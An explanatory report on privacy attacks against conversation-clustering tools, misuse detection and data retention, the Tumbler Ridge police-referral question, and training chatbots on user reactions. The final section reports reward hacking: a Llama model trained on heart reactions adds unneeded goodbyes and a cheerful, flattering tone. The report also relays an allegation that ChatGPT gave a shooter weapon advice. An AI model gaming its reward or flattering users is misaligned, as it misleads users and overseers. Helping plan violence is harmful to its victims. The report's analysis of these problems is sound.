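Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar tools at other companies share the weakness, but they did not test their attack on those tools. OpenAI's system removes identifiers with a tool called Privacy Filter, sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed categories can reveal much less private information than free text can, although planted accounts could still help a small group reach the 100-user minimum.

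### Anthropic's reply and the rejoinder

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described better filtering and tighter access as possible remedies. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines saw the attack as a new version of a weakness in minimum group sizes that researchers had known about for decades. He conceded that the tool might not need differential privacy in practice, since Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly and analysed only samples. But he objected that Anthropic had called the design private without saying what kind of attacker it could withstand.

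Both points soon needed updating. In August 2026, Anthropic released the clusters from the three outside studies to the public, along with a written threat model, which is a statement of whom the system must withstand and what counts as a successful attack. The model lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group
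- exposing an organisation's confidential activity

The attacker in this model is competent and motivated, can use any public information and the best available AI, and knows how the tool works. An attack can succeed without narrowing the data down to one person.

The Imperial College London team had two weeks, this document, the clusters and $1,000 of Claude credits, and did not identify any user. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since it exposed no identifiable person, small group or organisation. But it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases, and test future releases with the team's method before publishing them.

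Anthropic's threat model also covers an attacker who plants conversations, which Anthropic considers possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic reveals the dates of a sample only after the study, so the attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researcher was asking. The conversations would also have to be randomly sampled, land in the right cluster, and get past both automated checks and staff who read every description. Anthropic thinks a malicious researcher would achieve little too, because researchers never run the tool themselves and their questions are reviewed and tested on WildChat.

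Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out the attacker who had beaten the tool in their experiments. The Imperial team received finished clusters, so it could not plant any conversations. They also argue that working with outside researchers gives some people advance knowledge of a study's design, and that publishing the results gives those people or their acquaintances a reason to attack. On the effort an attack would take, they cite one of Anthropic's own reports as evidence that malicious actors already send conversations to Claude on a huge scale. They think an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most practical one.

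Both sides accept that the attack could work in principle, and neither disputes that the Imperial team failed to identify anyone from the published data. That failure is decent evidence that people who only read the clusters would struggle to identify anyone, although two weeks is a short time and the data will stay public for years. The two sides disagree about how hard it would be to get enough planted conversations into a real study, and about whether Anthropic may count that difficulty as a privacy protection.

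Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about how difficult the attack would be for an ordinary snoop. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the attacker must plant about a thousand conversations for each one that reaches the tool. The target's chat also has only a 0.1% chance of being sampled, and planting more conversations doesn't improve that chance. A patient attacker could still go after thousands of targets at once, a few of whom would be in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues have not tested whether the attack works on many people at once.

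Anthropic's argument about planting is weaker against someone close to a study. It depends on attackers not knowing the dates and questions beforehand, even though Anthropic says that it treats no part of a study's configuration as secret. The outside groups knew their own questions in advance. METR's sample also had to span the release of a new Claude model, so anyone who knew the plan could have narrowed down the dates. There is no sign that anybody exploited this. Anthropic could remove most of this weakness by sampling only from a period that ended before it discussed the study with outsiders.

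An experiment could settle much of what is still uncertain. Anthropic could create accounts for invented patients, make sure some of their chats enter a real sample, and pay a team to plant conversations through ordinary accounts. Nobody has tried this yet, and the 17% from a sample of 1,000 and the clean result from Imperial measure different things.

### When a fact about a group harms its members

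Summaries that expose no individual could still harm a group. Anthropic's threat model includes the example of a summary that reveals a sensitive fact about the members of one recognisable local congregation. How small a group must be before a summary threatens its members' privacy depends on how sensitive the fact is. Anthropic considers it much less serious to narrow a cluster to twenty real people who like swimming than to twenty who have asked for advice on ending a relationship.

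How much of the group a fact applies to also matters. Suppose a manager can tell from a description that some of the 20 nurses on a particular hospital ward want help resigning. If 3 asked for help, a manager who knew only that number would put the chance that any given nurse had asked at 15%. If 18 asked, the chance would be 90%. In the second case, a manager who stopped paying for the ward's training would also hurt the two nurses who plan to stay, even if they have never used Claude.

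Differential privacy would not stop a manager from learning from a cluster summary that 18 nurses want to resign. Removing any one nurse's data would leave 17 who want to resign, and the manager would draw the same conclusion. Requiring at least 50 users per cluster would block this summary, but it would allow the same finding about a company with 500 employees.

Anthropic does not count findings about large populations as privacy harms. Its example is that some Claude users are looking for jobs, which is true of millions of people and identifies none of them. Comparing languages, Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for the elderly, which seems equally harmless. But if a study found that speakers of one language asked unusually often how to avoid deportation, the authorities could use it to justify checks on everyone who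 speaks that language, even though it identified nobody. Anthropic leaves such cases to the people who design and approve each study. They would have to notice the danger themselves, because such a cluster could be large, contain no private details and pass every automatic check.

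## Finding misuse in conversation records

Anthropic Insights drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts. This rule protects Ruth, but it also hides a lone fraudster's requests for fake invoices from the staff. To catch such people, developers need misuse detection, the search of interaction logs for users who break the developer's rules against activities such as fraud, hacking and weapons work. Unlike a study of usage, which can simply describe and count what users do, misuse detection has to identify particular accounts before the developer can act on them.

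### One message, one account, many accounts

Some misuse is visible in a single message, some only in an account's behaviour over time, and some only when a developer compares many accounts.

| Level | What gives the misuse away | What the developer has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One message | The request or the reply breaks a rule by itself, as with instructions for a bomb | Nothing once it has sent the reply |
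| One account over time | A pattern across requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden question | That account's prompts and replies, for days or weeks |
| A network | Coordinated activity across accounts that look unrelated | Records from many accounts, covering the same weeks |

A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden) can check individual messages immediately, and the developer can then discard the text. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company runs real-time classifiers on all traffic, including traffic from business customers whose text it does not store. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for those customers. Checking messages individually can miss misuse because many messages are harmful only in context. For example, a polite email asking customers to confirm their account details could come from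 a bank or a thief.

An account's history often shows whether someone else has taken it over. If a hospital has used Claude for months to summarise guidelines and someone suddenly starts using its account to probe other companies' servers, that person has probably stolen the hospital's credentials. The developer can notice the change only if it has some record of how the hospital normally uses Claude.

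Detecting networks of accounts takes the most data, because the developer has to compare activity from different accounts at the same time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a developer cannot do this if it analyses each interaction separately and then discards the data. For its most capable models, Anthropic chose to keep data for 30 days. This is a compromise, because if an operation runs for six months, most of its early traces will be gone by the time anyone looks.

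Grouping similar conversations into clusters can help find networks of accounts. Using the 2024 version of Anthropic's tool, Tamkin and colleagues found a group of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam meant to rank highly in search engines. One such request looks like ordinary marketing copy, but the pattern stands out when the tool groups nearly identical requests from many accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts, so someone must have traced the cluster back to them. The privacy protections in the published studies do not apply in the same way to enforcement.

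Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. The tool can colour each cluster by the scores its conversations received from a safety classifier. If a cluster about tabletop role-playing games scores high for violence, the classifier is probably mislabelling fictional sword fights as threats. If a cluster with an alarming description scores low, the classifier may be missing something. Because the two systems assess the same conversations separately, differences between their results show staff where to look. The comparison does not show which system is right, and both could miss the same thing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost only $48.81.

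### What the threat reports describe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and copying of Claude by other developers. Only one, a copying case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

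One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from listing targets for phishing emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing campaigns, the human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions the AI followed.

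Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole several keys that let a company's software use an AI model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer that looked only at the account would have thought the customer was responsible, and a permanent ban would have punished the victim of the theft.

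A 30-day record would cover those three weeks, so investigators could reconstruct what happened, but it might not have helped them stop the intrusion. In another intrusion described in the report, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so reviewers who opened an alert the next morning would have been too late.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. They are good evidence of what people can do with Claude, but not of how often they do it, and the report leaves out any operations that Anthropic missed. A separate analysis covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. That is about 16 accounts a week, few enough for people to examine individually. Anthropic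 concluded that technical skill no longer separates the dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they organise AI systems to work together matters more. A single message is therefore an even poorer guide to what a person can carry out, however skilled the question sounds.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has more about deception, including case studies of two scams and four covert influence operations. In the announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI observes that these actors usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator also used other AI models. OpenAI's logs would therefore contain only part of that operation. Even with better detection, OpenAI would need other companies to share their findings to see the rest.

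### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

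That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The content is also weak evidence, because a request for help with code looks the same whether the answer ends up in a product or in a competitor's training data. A developer can therefore recognise distillation mainly by comparing accounts.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Some of these methods detect distillation, and others make the harvested text less useful. The most valuable text is the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language news report on the work by 许, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on Claude's output. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard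 programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning clearly reduces what a copier gains, though summaries still seem useful.

The 90 to 99% figure includes only harvesting that Anthropic recognised, so the true reduction may be smaller. Anthropic has a commercial reason to look hard, since it is protecting its own product, but it loses revenue when it blocks distillers, because they pay for their traffic. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens (the fragments of words by which developers bill customers) and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began harvesting.

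The classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning raises a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time. Since late September, Anthropic has charged for requests that such classifiers block, so customers pay even when a request is blocked by mistake.

### Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

The effect of a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% depends on how rare the misuse is. Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic estimated that about 0.002% of conversations, or 5 in 250,000, contained requests that broke its election rules. After the vote, it said that such misuse had remained rare.

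Imagine a detector that catches 95% of these requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In 250,000 conversations it would produce:

- about 5 real alerts (95% of 5)
- about 250 false alerts (0.1% of 249,995)

Of roughly 255 alerts, fewer than 2% are real. The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that break the rule, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. With c = 0.95 and f = 0.001, the answer is 1.9% for p = 0.002%, 49% for p = 0.1% and 91% for p = 1%. The same detector is nearly useless as proof in the first case and quite convincing in the last.

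Catching more of the violations would hardly help, because even a detector that missed none would raise 250 false alarms. To make half the alerts real, the developer would need to cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 innocent conversations to about 1 in 50,000. This may be possible for some kinds of misuse, since the count of 5 in 250,000 implies very few false alarms.

A developer that banned every flagged user would punish about 50 innocent people for each guilty one. Having a person check each alert first could prevent this, but it becomes expensive at scale. With ten million conversations a day, the same detector would raise about 10,200 alerts a day. At three minutes per alert, checking them would take 64 people working full-time, and only about one alert in 54 would be a real violation. Reviewers who nearly always see innocent conversations will probably start to dismiss alerts too quickly.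 Review would also reduce users' privacy, because reviewers would read the political conversations of 250 people who had done nothing wrong to find five who had.

Putting a second automatic check between the detector and the reviewers is better. If it also catches 95% of real violations and passes on only 1% of the false alarms, the 255 alerts shrink to about seven, of which roughly 64% are real. However, the two checks together miss about 10% of violations instead of 5%. The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both are language models that misread satire in the same way, both will flag the satirist's conversation and a reviewer will see it.

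An account's history is also evidence, but a developer has to use it carefully. If false alarms struck 0.1% of innocent conversations at random, a person with 100 such conversations would have a 9.5% chance of at least one, so a rule that acted on a single flag would catch a large share of the heaviest users. Requiring three flags would reduce that chance to about 0.015%, but only if the false alarms were random. A nurse who often asks about overdoses, or a novelist who writes about poisoners, will set off the same classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so three alerts about one account may all come from one misunderstanding.

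### Keeping business data for 30 days

Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers could use all of its generally available models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps all prompts and replies from these models for 30 days, and longer if its safety systems flag them or the law requires it. The rule did not affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

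By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic also said it did not want the data for training.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, accepted the safety argument but still had trouble with the rule. Their objections would apply even if Anthropic kept every promise it had made. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts. Some firms handle legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and strict rules govern who may see them. An Anthropic reviewer who opened such a document, even for a good reason, could cause the customer to break those rules.

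On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, stolen credentials or work on biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations.

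Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in November. Each alert arrives as a "Safety Case" without prompts or replies, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is planned. On some of those clouds, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists EFS as one of three arrangements for handling customers' data.

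This seems a good solution when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know, and its security team can tell a thief from a new employee better than Anthropic can. But the bank also has to deal with false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Anthropic also learns less from mistakes, because it may not use the conversations to improve its classifiers.

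EFS works less well if the customer is the one misusing Claude, since the alert then goes to the wrongdoer's own organisation. Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting eligibility and continuing to run its real-time classifiers on everything, and it can also withdraw the arrangement. A network spread over several customers is also harder to detect, because the evidence would be in separate stores under separate keys, and a pattern that is obvious across five companies might look unremarkable in each.

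Eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention while they waited for EFS. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule because it thought that judging requests one at a time was not enough for models this capable. By making this exception, it accepted a risk it had described as serious, for some months and for customers it had reason to trust.

### Whether to call the police

Bans and alerts protect the developer's product and its customers. The hardest decisions concern people outside the conversation whom a user might hurt. Psychotherapists face a similar question about their patients. Their duty to warn goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the Supreme Court of California held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

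On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. Her victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of concerning behaviour but had not told the police, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), by The Canadian Press.

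Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI. In July, the provincial government was planning legal action over the company's failure to alert the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). B.C.'s attorney general has asked the federal government for a law that would ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies, practices and chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, so the commissioner still lacks some of the evidence on how the company handled the account.

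Later reporting also criticized ChatGPT's replies. Follman (2026) investigated the conversations in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, and Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays the allegation that ChatGPT advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If that is right, ChatGPT should have refused at the time, regardless of what OpenAI later decided about contacting the police. If any of those chats took place after June 2025, closing one account had not stopped her from using ChatGPT.

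The best argument for referral is that closing an account neither disarms a dangerous person nor warns anybody. It also prevents the developer from seeing what that person does next. The developer may be the only one who knows about a planned attack. If the person has told only a chatbot, no friend has a chance to act, and there may be no other trace of the plan until it is too late.

The main argument against reporting users to the police is that very few of them will attack anyone. A therapist knows each patient and has perhaps a few dozen, while a developer has text from a vast number of strangers, many of whom write fiction, vent or make jokes in bad taste. A user might type in anger that she wants to hurt her manager. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 100 will attack somebody this year. Its software and reviewers together identify 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag only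 one in 100,000 of the others. Even with that extraordinary accuracy, the police would receive about 1,080 names, 1,000 of them wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a referral is correct, B the harm that a correct referral prevents on average, and C the harm that a wrong one does. Referral does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

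In the example, p is about 7.4%. If a correct referral prevents 100 times as much harm as a wrong one causes, the developer should refer anyone whose chance of being dangerous exceeds 1%, so it should give the police all 1,080 names. But if the police can prevent only one attack in ten, perhaps because the person has not yet committed a crime, B falls to 10 times C. The threshold then rises to 9%, and the same referrals do more harm than good. Whether the developer should refer people therefore depends heavily on what the police can do with a name, which the developer does not control.

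The harm from wrongly referring users to the police is also easy to underestimate. A visit from armed officers can harm somebody in a mental health crisis. People who hear about such visits may stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, including some whom a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. Authorities in some countries treat dissent as a threat, so a developer that reports users to the police in every country will sometimes report people to the authorities they need protection from.

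By the same reasoning, calling the police requires more certainty than closing an account. A wrongful ban is an annoyance, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. OpenAI's decision to close the account therefore does not prove that it knew enough to refer the user to the police. The case for a referral depends on whether its staff could see a target, a weapon or a plan in June 2025, or only disturbing talk. It would help just as much to know how many other accounts OpenAI closed that summer over similar conversations, and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone, because people looking back from the shooting see only the one account that turned out to matter.

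A reasonable policy would have trained people, never a classifier, decide whether to refer a user. It would let them refer anyone who names a target or describes practical preparations, even if no attack seems imminent. Requiring an imminent threat would rule out most warnings that come early enough to be useful. In vaguer cases, the developer could have the chatbot urge the user to contact a crisis service, which would do little harm if the alarm were false.

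Such a policy works only if someone at the developer is allowed to read the conversation. Under EFS, the customer's security team would have that access instead, and the customer would decide whether to call the police about its own employee.

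## User reactions as a training reward

In misuse detection, the developer judges its users. Users also judge the chatbot, with hearts, thumbs and complaints, and a developer can train the next version to earn better judgements. Han and colleagues, who did this at Meta, call the method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback. Their case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Annotators have different priorities from the people who use the chatbot.
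2. Users' reactions reveal users' priorities.
3. Developers should therefore train the chatbot to earn good reactions.

Han and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They treat users' reactions as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, and they also trained on annotators' judgements.

### Whether annotators and users disagree

Han and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to have annotators and users rate the same replies. Some indirect evidence suggests that outsiders are poor at reading other people. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported for their own posts with those that annotators and language models identified in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Posts are not chatbot replies, but an annotator who misreads Ruth's mood will probably also misjudge which reply she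 would want.

Users also want different kinds of answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. About 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. No single set of annotator guidelines can suit both groups, but a reward model that pools everyone's reactions has the same problem. The finding is therefore a better argument for adapting to each user than for replacing annotators.

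### From hearts to a score

Users of the Meta AI chatbot leave a Love reaction, a heart emoji, on about 0.1% of its replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs as a training reward partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

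This link doesn't show that leaving hearts causes people to come back, since people who like the product may do both. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the usual rate of hearts, which is 0.1%. Meta's training later raised that rate by 28%, to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%.

Next, Han and colleagues trained a user signal model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. The model outputs a probability for each example, and the penalty is a negative logarithm, as for an ordinary reward model. Because of the extra hearts, the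 probabilities are much too high, but they can still rank replies.

To test how much accuracy is lost by training on single replies instead of pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly removed one reply from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs. But every remaining reply in that test had a correct label, whereas nearly all the labels in heart data mean only that the user didn't react.

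P[Love] scores a reply that got a heart above one that did not about 85% of the time. Some of this success probably comes from recognising the kind of conversation, since the two replies usually come from different chats. More impressively, when Han and colleagues scored replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, the versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make P[Love] useful for spotting, before release, a version that users will like less.

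None of those ten versions had been trained to raise its P[Love] score, so the correlation does not show that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is trained on it.

### Who leaves a heart

Of a million replies, about 1,000 get a heart and 999,000 do not. The hearts cluster in emotional chats with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they end a conversation. This is selection bias: the occasions that produce a reaction differ systematically from the ones that don't. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple formula:

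Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, T is 1 if the user is inclined to react on this occasion, and Y is 1 if the developer sees a reaction. When Y is 0, the user may have disliked the reply or may not have bothered to react.

Suppose that users like exactly half the replies in both practical and emotional chats, but react more readily in the emotional ones:

| | Practical questions | Emotional chats |
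|---|---|---|
| Replies | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Replies that users liked | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Hearts per 1,000 liked replies | 1 | 6 |
| Hearts | 400 | 600 |

Users leave heart reactions six times as often in emotional chats as in other chats, although they are equally happy with both. A classifier that treats the lack of a reaction as a negative rating counts 499,000 replies as failures even though users liked them.

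Because training compares replies to the same prompt, the gap between the two kinds of chat would do little harm unless the classifier links it to wording. Warm phrases are more common in emotional chats, so the classifier may learn to reward them, even in an answer about a tax form.

Wang and colleagues try to correct the bias by estimating both how likely the user is to like a reply and how likely the user is to react. They prove that the correction works if the estimates of who liked what are right. This condition is hard to meet because the log contains only the product of the two likelihoods. If 0.3% of replies get a heart, users could like 50% of replies and react to 0.6% of those, or like 5% and react to 6%. Wang and colleagues tested the method on existing ratings, hiding some to imitate silent users, so it remains unclear how well it works when users are actually silent. A developer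 could learn more by asking a random sample of users what they thought, if most of them answered.

Even users who answer may not give their full opinion. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a model interviewed people about their chats. Their explicit ratings were much more lenient than their interview answers and only weakly correlated with them. Hearts are also a poor guide to accuracy. Users often gave them to factual answers that seemed correct, but P[Love] was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

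Reactions do reveal something about users' priorities, then, but mostly about what moves certain users to react.

### What training on hearts did

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a large Llama model, each with a different weight on the P[Love] reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The other rewards were the same in all three versions: a helpfulness score based on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety score, with a weight of 0.3.

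The training judged each reply by only one of the three rewards, depending on the prompt. It used instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, attempts to provoke harmful replies for safety, and real users' messages for Love. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training used the one that scored highest on that prompt's reward. A charming but useless reply could therefore win on the Love prompts. The main restraints on this were what the chatbot had learned from the other prompts and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

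| | No Love weight | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test. The 28% rise is reliable, but the 9.7% rise is uncertain, with an error range of about 1% to 19%.

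Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because only differences between helpfulness scores matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's 52% of the time, which is a modest loss, although the moderate version was no safer than the aggressive one.

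The increase in goodbyes was stranger, because the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye to people who were not leaving, and did so repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people both say warm goodbyes and give hearts after a chat that has gone well. Adding a farewell raises the P[Love] score without increasing the satisfaction it was meant to measure, which is a form of reward hacking.

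Goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts and said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies. If saying "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, those extra replies would account for only about 21 of the 280. The rest probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

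It is doubtful that users in general wanted that tone. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, 84.5% of users preferred serious, professional replies and only 4.9% preferred casual, friendly ones. WildChat's users are not Meta's, and a model inferred their preferences, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the users who send hearts are an unusual minority.

Both trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Many of the dropped questions were probably formulas such as "How can I help you further?", and losing those does little harm. But in one of Han and colleagues' examples, an unhappy user gets reassurance and a list of resources instead of the question "What's on your mind?" A chatbot trained this way seems less likely to ask Ruth how she would pay her rent in the third month, a question she needed somebody to ask.

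P[Love] also gives low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. If a man asks how to get into his former wife's email, a refusal protects her, but she is not in the chat to react to it. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' follow-up messages, checks refusals separately so that an angry response does not count against a justified refusal. This seems the better approach, and it need not lose much data, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in the two collections they studied.

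So even if both premises are true, the argument for training on reactions fails at its last step. It requires reactions to keep revealing users' priorities after the chatbot has learned to prompt them, and the goodbyes suggest that they do so less and less. The priorities of people outside the chat also matter. The argument better supports using P[Love] as one check before a release, where the score is optimized much less. Han and colleagues recommend this, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they have not tested this. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, distrust a new version if their reward model scores its responses above the old version's more than 65% of the time. Flattery is a more serious risk than needless goodbyes, and in April 2025 it led OpenAI to withdraw an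 update to its GPT-4o model.

### Learning from the next message

A heart reaction suggests that a user liked a reply, but not what was good about it or how to improve it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluative signals, which indicate how good a reply was, from directive signals, which indicate what to change. "Thanks, looks good" is evaluative, while a complaint that the model should have checked a file first is directive. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) makes a similar division. Purchases show whether a recommendation worked, and customers' messages help explain why it failed.

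Users also correct models far more often than they praise them. When Jin and colleagues had a model sort the user messages in WildChat, 26.5% were retries of a request with some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with feedback.

Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For comparison, they trained another copy on replies it had regenerated without seeing the feedback. A model judge preferred the feedback-trained copy's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52% of the time, compared with 46% for the other copy. Most of this gain disappeared without heavy filtering, in which an existing reward model discarded bad rewrites, so the method still needed a separate model to decide which users to learn from.

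Liu and colleagues are more sceptical. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers where users had complained, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on those answers. Including the complaints generally helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. In the worst case, a model scored 32 on WildBench with the complaints and 52 without them. Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to guess at unstated wishes makes a model worse at following clear instructions.

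Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the fault lies partly with the judges. They gave models 1,000 real replies that had drawn complaints. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it was shown the complaint and 70% when it was not, compared with 53% and 26% for a small model. In cases where only the reply written with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model judge that did not see the complaint preferred that reply just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

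Their main point is convincing, because a judge that does not know what the user wanted cannot give a reply credit for providing it. This could explain why Liu and colleagues saw little benefit in some tests, but probably not a drop from 52 to 32. The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers. Feedback also helped in a test with deliberately damaged replies, where the right fix was known and the checks were much more reliable. The small model repaired 78% of these replies with feedback and 43% without it.

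Even a correct complaint may not apply to other users. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has explained what she wants, but the next user may want meat. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected as reasons to change the answer for all users who ask the same thing.

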